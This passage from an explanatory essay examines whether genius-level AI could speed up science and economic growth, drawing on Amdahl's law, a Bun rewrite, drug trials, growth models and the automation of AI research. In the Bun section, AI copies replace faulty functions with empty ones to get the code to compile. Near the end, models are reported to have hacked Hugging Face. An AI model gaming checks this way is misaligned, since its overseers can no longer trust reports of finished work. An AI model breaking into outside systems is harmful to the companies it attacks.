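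Anissimov is more convincing when he argues that experiments needn't take as long as they do. A better mind could make them smaller and quicker, run many at once, and choose the most informative ones. He describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also notes that radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived during the six years of the Second World War, and estimates that innovation was three to four times faster than before. But several of these inventions already existed in some form in 1939, and even a fourfold speed-up is below the sixfold minimum for a singularity-scale change.

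The wartime speed-up also took much more than thinking. The LessWrong post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* uses the atomic bomb to show that a founding idea may be only a small part of an achievement. Einstein published his equation relating mass and energy in 1905. Physicists needed decades of further research before anyone could plan a bomb, and the Manhattan Project then involved over 100,000 people. Most of them built and ran the plants that enriched uranium and made plutonium.

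Some of this labour made up for missing knowledge. Nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built large plants for several methods at once. A cleverer team might have needed fewer plants, but it would still have needed some. The workers also worked at the same time, so their number makes the delay look longer than it was. To estimate how much AI could have sped up the project, we would need to know how much of its time, rather than its labour, was spent on thinking.

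### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which set the limit for free and instant genius, also covers thinking that is merely faster. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a project's time is thinking, and that AI makes the thinking *k* times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/k}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, half of them spent thinking. If AI thinks 100 times faster, those 50 weeks shrink to half a week, but the other 50 remain. The project then takes 50.5 weeks, only about twice as fast as before. If thinking took 90 of the 100 weeks, the project would take 10.9 weeks, about nine times as fast.

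| Share of time spent thinking | AI thinks 10 times faster | AI thinks 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

When thinking takes up half of a project's time, making it more than ten times faster brings almost no further benefit. For an AI that thinks 100 times faster to speed up the whole project six-fold, thinking must take up at least 84% of the time.

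### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some projects consist almost entirely of mental work, such as the one Sumner (2026) described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory when they have finished with it. Mistakes in this kept making Bun crash or waste memory. Rust is a language whose compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many such mistakes. But Sumner estimated that translating Bun's 535,496 lines by hand would take three engineers a year, during which they couldn't fix or add anything else. He says his team would never have done it.

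In May 2026, copies of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not yet public, translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Up to 64 copies then worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. None of the first draft worked, and at one stage the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They continued until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. At Anthropic's list prices, the model use would have cost about $165,000.

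Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's product. Outside evidence supports one of his claims, that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, now runs on the Rust version. The programmer Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of the tool. The estimate of a year is also plausible. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that engineers expect to take nine months can easily take 18, because the old program keeps changing while they work.

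Eleven days instead of a year is a 33-fold speed-up, but the figure depends on the end point you choose. The new code reached Claude Code's users on 17 June, 45 days after the project began. If a translation by hand had needed the same 34 days of checks and preparation at the end, it would have taken 399 days, so the speed-up to release was about nine-fold. Even in a job without physical experiments, the checks and preparation after the writing took three quarters of the time.

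The copies also needed supervision. At first they interfered with each other's files. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones. He spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and changing the instructions. The translation introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed, but removed 128 old ones.

This task was unusually convenient because the copies had a working program to imitate and a million automatic checks. But plenty of other drudgery is similar, and critics should leave most of it out when they add up the dull work needed to put an idea to use.

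### An enzyme in 21 hours, or four years

Biology involves both kinds of drudgery. Anthropic set up a biology group with its own laboratory in spring 2026 and published the group's first result in September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Its scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and poorly understood reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20.

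One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to one of the enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The row looked like CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. Such a search would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

After that, the work slowed to human speed, because people carried out all the laboratory experiments. These showed that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, and that the apparent discovery was the larger system around it.

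A few days later the New York Times reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues had been studying the enzymes for four years. The Insider's summary, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, says that he first found them in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had also given Claude drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he thinks Claude's finding matched his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't learned from users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

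If Claude drew on Mestre's drafts, the case is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries. But even if it didn't, we can't conclude that AI did four years' work in 21 hours. The Copenhagen group had found the enzymes near the start of those four years and spent the rest trying to understand them. The agents also searched DNA that other scientists had taken decades to collect and sequence. AI can very quickly find what scientists have overlooked in such data, but after that, progress will depend on how fast laboratories can produce more.

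### From a discovery to a medicine

Turning a discovery into a medicine takes much longer. The table shows round, illustrative figures for how long each stage takes for a drug today, and a guess at how long it would take if AI did all the thinking and paperwork instantly.

| Stage | Today | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal research | 5 years | 2 years |
| Phase 1: safety in a small group | 1.5 years | 1 year |
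| Phase 2: first evidence that the drug works | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| Phase 3: large comparison with other treatments or a placebo | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Total | 13 years | 8 years |

The drug arrives five years sooner, but the whole process is only 1.6 times faster. Most of those five years are saved before the first patient takes the drug.

This fits what has happened with AI-designed drugs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for a drug against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The early research went unusually quickly, and in 2025 the company published encouraging results from a small phase 2 trial. But patients still had to take it for weeks while doctors measured their breathing, and only a larger and longer trial can show how much the drug helps.

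### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, who has worked as a biologist himself, agrees with much of Kelly's argument. He writes that intelligence isn't "magic fairy dust" and lists five things that limit what it can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
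- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears have held back technologies that work, including nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it runs out of planes. But he thinks the limits will loosen over time. For example, a clever enough biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He therefore guesses that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up.

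He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives perhaps more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. He adds that the discoveries could often have been made years earlier, and that most don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once.

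None of this is conclusive. The same people may succeed repeatedly partly because early success brings them money and talented students. CRISPR, Amodei's example of a late discovery, is also less clear than he suggests. He says biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. In the 1980s, however, they had only noticed strange repeats in bacterial DNA. They showed experimentally that the repeats were part of an immune system only in 2007, and turned it into an editing tool in 2012. Some of those 25 years went on necessary laboratory work. The system Anthropic announced is now roughly where CRISPR was in the 1980s, so how long it takes to find its function, and perhaps a use, will be a useful test.

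Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The first would be at least as fast on average, but the two views are consistent if each round of experiments has a minimum length and any number of projects can run side by side. Five consecutive one-year rounds take five years, however many geniuses are available. Five consecutive eight-year rounds, each as long as the faster drug programme in the table, take 40 years, so Amodei's estimate depends on making each round much shorter.

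### Could trials take a year?

He thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he believes two months would have been possible. He argues that trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but mostly because so many drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and it takes a huge study to measure such a small benefit.

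The statistics support him on this point. Suppose that a trial compares two groups of patients, whose results have a standard deviation of σ, and the drug improves the average result by δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients. A weak drug with δ = 0.2σ needs 400 in each group, but one that works four times as well needs only 25. If AI designs much better drugs, testing whether they work will be much easier.

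Other delays would remain. Researchers testing even a perfect drug for preventing dementia would have to wait for untreated people to develop dementia, unless they found a reliable early warning sign. Rare side effects are no easier to detect when a drug works well. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

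The COVID vaccines could be tested quickly because the disease was so widespread. Within months, enough people in the placebo groups had caught it for researchers to see a difference from the vaccinated groups. Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public, so nearly all the remaining time went to testing and manufacturing.

That may seem to support Kelly, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on Amdahl's law. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop, but governments and companies greatly shortened the slow part by overlapping the stages of testing and paying for factories before they knew the results. So the part of a project that faster thinking can't shorten may still shrink if people want the result badly enough.

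### Ways round the wait

Better minds could also save time by testing more drugs at once and choosing them more carefully. In the table's last column, human trials and the regulator's review still take six years. Suppose each drug entering trials has a 10% chance of success. If researchers test one drug at a time, they need 60 years on average to find one that works. If they start 44 together, they have a 99% chance of at least one success after six years.

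Testing drugs in parallel saves decades without any improvement in thinking, but it requires enough money and patients for 44 trials. If AI could choose drugs with a 50% chance of success, seven trials would give the same 99% chance of at least one success. Good judgement can therefore make parallel testing far cheaper, though it would still take six years. As with copies of one AI, this works only if the attempts don't all share the same mistake, such as a wrong theory of the disease.

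Drug companies have used screening robots like the one Anissimov describes for decades. Yet in 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Possible reasons include stricter regulation and competition from good older drugs. Another is that a robot can test a compound very quickly on a simple preparation of proteins or cells, but the result may be a poor guide to what happens in a patient. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better cell and animal models, which could help more than extra robots.

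Anissimov also expects superintelligent machines to internalise whatever parts of the world they have tested and then simulate them millions of times faster than real life. Engineers already do something like this with bridges, because they know the relevant laws. Cells are much harder to simulate. To follow the atoms in a protein directly, a program has to move them forward by about a femtosecond, or 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds, at a time. At a million steps a second, simulating one second of the protein's motion would take about 32 years. AlphaFold avoids this by learning patterns from earlier measurements, but nobody has comparable measurements for most of what goes on in a living body.

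Robots are the most direct answer to a shortage of laboratory workers. A laboratory that runs day and night has 168 working hours a week instead of 40, or 4.2 times as many. But if half the time in an experiment is spent handling samples and half waiting for cells to grow, the experiment gets only 1.6 times faster, because the cells were already growing at night. Robots would add more by running many experiments at once.

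AI doesn't yet do much of this work, even in Anthropic's laboratory. The Insider reports that the company is investigating whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement, and Hindustan Times reports that Amodei hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment eventually. A million geniuses could design better robots and write their software very quickly, but people would still have to mine the metals, make the parts and put up the buildings, at least until there were enough robots to do it.

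## From more thinking to faster growth

Knowing that a medicine takes eight years to develop instead of thirteen isn't enough to work out how fast the whole economy would grow. Thousands of projects run at the same time, build on each other's results, and produce income that pays for more projects. Economists have a standard model of this process, and both optimists and sceptics about AI use versions of it.

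### Researchers, crowding and harder ideas

In the long run, income per person rises mostly because people find better ways of doing things. Economists call the stock of such knowledge *technology*. In the standard model, it grows at the rate

$$g=\delta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, it takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at the same rate forever.

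In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues checked this against data from many industries, products and firms. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate in each case by the number of researchers, and found that it was falling sharply almost everywhere. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

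Chips are one of the easier cases. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, or nearly five times for each doubling of effort. The return is much lower for the economy as a whole. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes from Bloom and colleagues' work an estimate that λ/β is about 0.32 for American productivity, which means that one doubling of research effort eventually produces only about a third of a doubling in technology.

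This helps to explain why long-run American growth has been so steady. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of an economics journal. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, but none of them changed the long-run rate. Perhaps it took all of those inventions, and ever more researchers, just to keep growth at 2%.

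### What a sudden crowd of researchers would do

A million copies of an AI running at 100 times human speed would make the world's research effort, measured in working hours, 45 times as large. Assume for now that each copy is only as good as an average scientist, that λ is 1 and β is 3, and that the copies have all the equipment they need. Assume also that before the copies arrived, technology grew by 1% a year and research effort by 3% a year, and that research effort keeps growing by 3% a year afterwards.

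| Years after the jump | Growth of technology with 10 times the research effort | Growth with 45 times the research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% a year | 45% a year |
| 1 | 7.9% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The extra researchers quickly find the easier ideas and are left with the harder ones, so growth falls back towards 1%. Technology ends up permanently 45<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 3.6 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

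The burst is still enormous. Technology improves by 33% in the first year but only 17% in the second. The first-year rate would pass the threshold for explosive growth if output kept up. The first decade would bring about 94 years' worth of progress at the old pace, which is close to Amodei's guess about biology and well above the sixfold minimum for a singularity-scale change. A tenfold increase in effort would bring about 50 years' worth, just under the minimum.

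Crowding spreads the same gain over a longer period. If λ is ½ and β is 1.5, technology still ends up 3.6 times as advanced, but the first decade brings about 49 years' worth of progress instead of 94.

Research effort has to keep rising for growth to stay high. In the model, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. With a ratio of one third, technology can improve by 30% a year indefinitely only if research effort more than doubles every year. Human researchers could never multiply that fast. AI researchers might, if their owners kept paying for more chips.

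### When growth pays for more researchers

Economic growth could pay for more AI workers, who would then produce more growth, as in Karnofsky's thought experiment about copying people. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a similar loop in economic history, an argument they credit to Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2021 report on the subject for Open Philanthropy. More output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up over the centuries. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries no longer had more children as their incomes rose. AI workers could restore it.

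Erdil and Besiroglu write output as *Y* = *AK*<sup>γ</sup>, where *K* includes every machine and AI worker. Suppose the economy doubles *K* and its spending on research. More capital alone multiplies output by 2<sup>γ</sup>, and the extra research eventually multiplies technology by 2<sup>0.32</sup>. Output therefore more than doubles if

$$\gamma+0.32>1$$

or if γ is above 0.68. Each doubling then comes sooner than the one before. This seems an easy condition to meet, because a second copy of every factory, with a second copy of its workforce, should produce about twice as much, which would make γ equal to 1.

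But the loop works only if AI and machines can do nearly all of the work. If people still have to do some essential part of it, the economy can't double its whole workforce just by spending money.

### Unlimited thinking and 25% more output

Suppose that output depends on thinking, *T*, and everything else, *X*, including manual labour, machines, land and energy. Economists often combine two inputs with a *constant elasticity of substitution* function:

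$$Y=\left[a\,T^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

With units chosen so that *T*, *X* and *Y* all start at 1, the weight *a* is the initial share of costs that goes on thinking. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are no use without right shoes to match. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity.

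With an elasticity of 0.5 and thinking weighted at 20%, the formula becomes

$$Y=\frac{1}{0.2/T+0.8/X}$$

Ten times as much thinking raises output by 22%. As *T* grows without limit, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.8 = 1.25, so unlimited thinking makes the economy only 25% larger. This is Amdahl's law again, with output in place of speed.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

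| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With a million times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 16 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.05 | about 40,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs is below 1, the other inputs limit how much the economy can produce. Above 1, output has no limit because thinking can completely replace the other inputs, which is hard to believe of food or steel. Even at exactly 1, a million times as much thinking makes the economy only 16 times as large.

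Nobody has measured the elasticity between thinking and everything else. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, and cites Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Both are well below 1. But these figures apply while people do each job in much the same way as before. Once a company can move a task from workers to machines, capital and labour become easier to substitute for each other than an elasticity of 0.3 implies.

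Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to AI. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2% or less at elasticities up to 0.5. They then suppose that AI does half of what labour does, which amounts to a third of the economy, infinitely well. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist puts this gain at 19% but attributes it to replacing half of all economic inputs, for which the formula gives 35%.

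These calculations hold *X* fixed, which leaves out the effect that matters most to people who expect a singularity. A million geniuses would spend much of their time inventing better machines, crops and power stations, all of which raise *X*. Estimating this effect requires applying the same kind of formula to research. Suppose that half the cost of research is thinking and half is equipment, materials and laboratory work, again with an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited thinking would then at most double effective research effort. Under the earlier assumptions, the first decade would bring roughly 18 years' worth of progress instead of 94.

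If thinking were 90% of the cost of research, unlimited thinking would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in research effort, and the decade would produce about 50 years' worth of progress. So thinking's share of research costs matters far more than whether there are a million copies of the AI or a billion. That share is close to 100% in mathematics and much lower in drug development, and the average for the whole economy depends on which fields matter most for growth.

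### Why economists disagree

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this kind of reasoning in an influential paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest stage in the history of automation. In their model, a few essential tasks that improve slowly can hold back growth even when machines do almost everything else. But if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas, growth can explode.

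Charles Jones has since tried to work out how long that would take. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the slow tasks weak links. An ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times the number of transistors people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated how quickly machines have taken over tasks since 1950 and projected the process into the future. Machines improve much faster than people do, so most of the benefit comes from moving more tasks to machines. They calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with today's machines doing the tasks that were already automated.

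In the simulations, if automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. This is impossible in a real economy, so it means only that growth has left the range in which the model makes sense. Incomes become infinite after about 23 years in a simplified version of the model, but the full simulation takes about 40 because the weak links hold growth back until machines have taken over nearly all of them.

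The historical estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each period, a step they call heroic. When they halved its estimate of the rate of automation, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved in private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also describe their numbers as preliminary.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the deeper criticism that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. In the model, each new idea improves all machines by the same proportion, whereas real companies would direct their research at whatever was slowing them down. The model also has no digital workers that a company could build in large numbers. Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

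Directed research is probably the more important omission for the genius-level argument. When a bottleneck appears, the people who control it can charge high prices, so finding a way round it is very profitable. A million geniuses might all work on making laboratory robots cheaper, for example. The model may therefore make bottlenecks look more permanent than they are, though some would be very hard to remove. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

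Other economists expect much less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and got 0.7 points, according to Jones and Tonetti. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would mean less than 1% more output, and theirs about 7%. But Acemoglu added up savings from tasks he expected AI to take over soon, so his estimate has little bearing on AI that matches the best human minds.

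Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming people develop sufficiently advanced AI.

| Forecast | What AI is assumed to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Takes over a limited set of tasks within a decade | Less than 0.1 points more productivity growth a year |
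| Aghion and Bunel | The same question with different data | 0.7 points more a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Continues past automation | Growth of 2.5% in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | Makes all machines improve as computers have | Growth near 10% by 2040 |
| Davidson | Effectively replaces human labour | 30% chance of explosive growth this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Replaces people in most or all tasks, if it arrives | About even odds, including the odds that it arrives |

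The middle column accounts for most of the disagreement. Someone could accept all of these models, none of which has a variable for genius, and still expect anything from almost no change to explosive growth, depending on how many tasks they think AI will take over and how soon.

### Do we need geniuses at all?

Some economists therefore think the debate about genius is a distraction. In their view, growth would explode if machines could do everything an ordinary worker does, including the dull tasks.

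Hanson worked out an early version in 2001. In his model, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, machines first take the jobs they are best at and eventually do most jobs. Growth then rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40%. He later described an economy run by *emulations*, software copies of scanned human brains. An emulation would be no cleverer than the person it came from, but its owner could copy it like any other file and give it any job, however tedious. In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the related argument that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs throughout the economy rather than from speeding up research.

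The ideas model gives this some support. Doubling the number of researchers eventually raises output by about a quarter, while doubling every worker and machine doubles it. But rich countries spend only around 3% of their income on research, so doubling research costs far less than doubling everything and at first adds much more output per dollar. The gains from broad automation can continue for longer, since a second doubling of workers and machines raises output by the same proportion as the first.

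Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what explosive growth would require even if technology stopped improving altogether. Let *c* be the cost of an AI system that does the work of one average American, and let *s* be the fraction of income that society saves and invests. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

$$c\le \$150{,}000\times s^{10/7}$$

They estimate *c* from how much computing the human brain does, with a best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, that much computing cost about $15,000. Society would then need to save about 20% of its income, but the AI workers would not need to be clever or even to improve. Western countries have often saved that much, and some East Asian countries have saved far more.

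Small changes in the assumptions can undo this striking result. The $15,000 covers chips and electricity, but not the body that most dull physical work requires. If adding a robot raised the cost to $50,000, society would have to save 46% of its income, and at $100,000 it would have to save 75%. The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times higher, even saving all income would barely be enough. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that hardware never gets cheaper, although its price has been falling for decades.

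Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss shortages of land and energy, customers who prefer human workers, and regulation. They think many of these objections are too vague about how fast growth could become before the limits applied. They take regulation more seriously, but point out that regulation might have to be worldwide and last a long time to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed automation would gain so much.

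This only partly supports the genius-level argument. It implies that AI no cleverer than people could bring about a singularity-scale change, but by supplying physical labour, which genius alone does not provide. Genius-level AI that works only through computers would leave a large part of the economy dependent on human labour, so the calculations that put a ceiling on growth would still apply to it. Ordinary AI with cheap robots would face fewer such limits. Genius-level AI could also come first and design the robots, though people would have to build the first ones.

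### What happens when code becomes cheap

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI writes a lot of code and every later stage leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for others to check. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most companies could expect.

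The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in ten months. AI caused only part of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Two other methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these figures understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

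Developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and more of the additional pull requests were new features or bug fixes than routine maintenance. But the benefit was concentrated in newer code. Using AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

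The bottleneck moved to the people who check the code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The company responded by automating the checks as well. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of their changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, although many kinds of fault wouldn't lead to a reversal.

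This is roughly what Coey's criticism would predict. A company with a strong reason to remove a bottleneck removed much of it within months, without needing a genius. However, He and colleagues counted changes to the code, so they couldn't tell whether customers got a better product.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work through later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that suggest the next few lines of code to agents that complete a whole task unsupervised. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them.

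| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is about 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. At that elasticity, if a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26%.

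The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates how much is lost. AI may write longer code for the same job, and one release can contain many more improvements than another. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and most of the data come from public projects rather than the private software that companies use.

A more basic problem is that reviewing code and deciding what to release are also intellectual work. An AI that writes code quickly but needs a person to check it isn't genius-level, so an elasticity measured with today's tools can't show what would happen if AI did every stage well. The company in He and colleagues' study had already begun handing review over to AI. If genius-level AI took over the rest, much of the decline in the table could disappear.

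It couldn't do the same for the software's users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, very sharply in Apple's, but the total use that new apps get in their first three months hasn't increased in any. A growing share of new apps get almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, in which case better AI would help, or people may need more time to discover the good ones. But people also have limited time to spend on apps each day, and cleverer programmers can't increase it.

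## AI that improves AI

AI companies depend less on their customers' limited time than app developers do, because they are the first users of their own products. If a company's AI finds a better way to train models, the company can immediately use the improved model in its own research. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop. If it works, genius-level AI might need to succeed at only one kind of research, and its smarter successors could handle everything else.

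AI research also avoids many of the obstacles that slow other fields. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, but a small experiment on a language model can finish in hours. A program can often score the result, so nobody has to judge ten thousand proposals by hand. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to automate this work and better data on it than anyone else. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, whose employers are trying to build the loop. The paper estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands that the leading companies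 now employ.

A company also needs few people's consent to change its own software, though it needs some. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face.

### Engelbart's mouse

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the loop for weeks in late 2008 on Hanson's blog. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. Evolution had produced brains and brains had produced science, but scientists had never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite itself would not have this limit.

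Hanson replied that progress comes from many small improvements, most of which soon leak to competitors. He thought a mind's power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, which no small team could build up alone. One of his examples was the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, which invented the mouse in the 1960s and set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. The laboratory was brilliant, but it didn't get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback loop from Engelbart's tools was too weak, because a mouse helps with a small part of a programmer's job and doesn't improve the programmer's brain.

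Later AI gives both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. Language models get their knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have models of similar strength. Both facts fit Hanson's view. But the models learn all this through one fairly simple, general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

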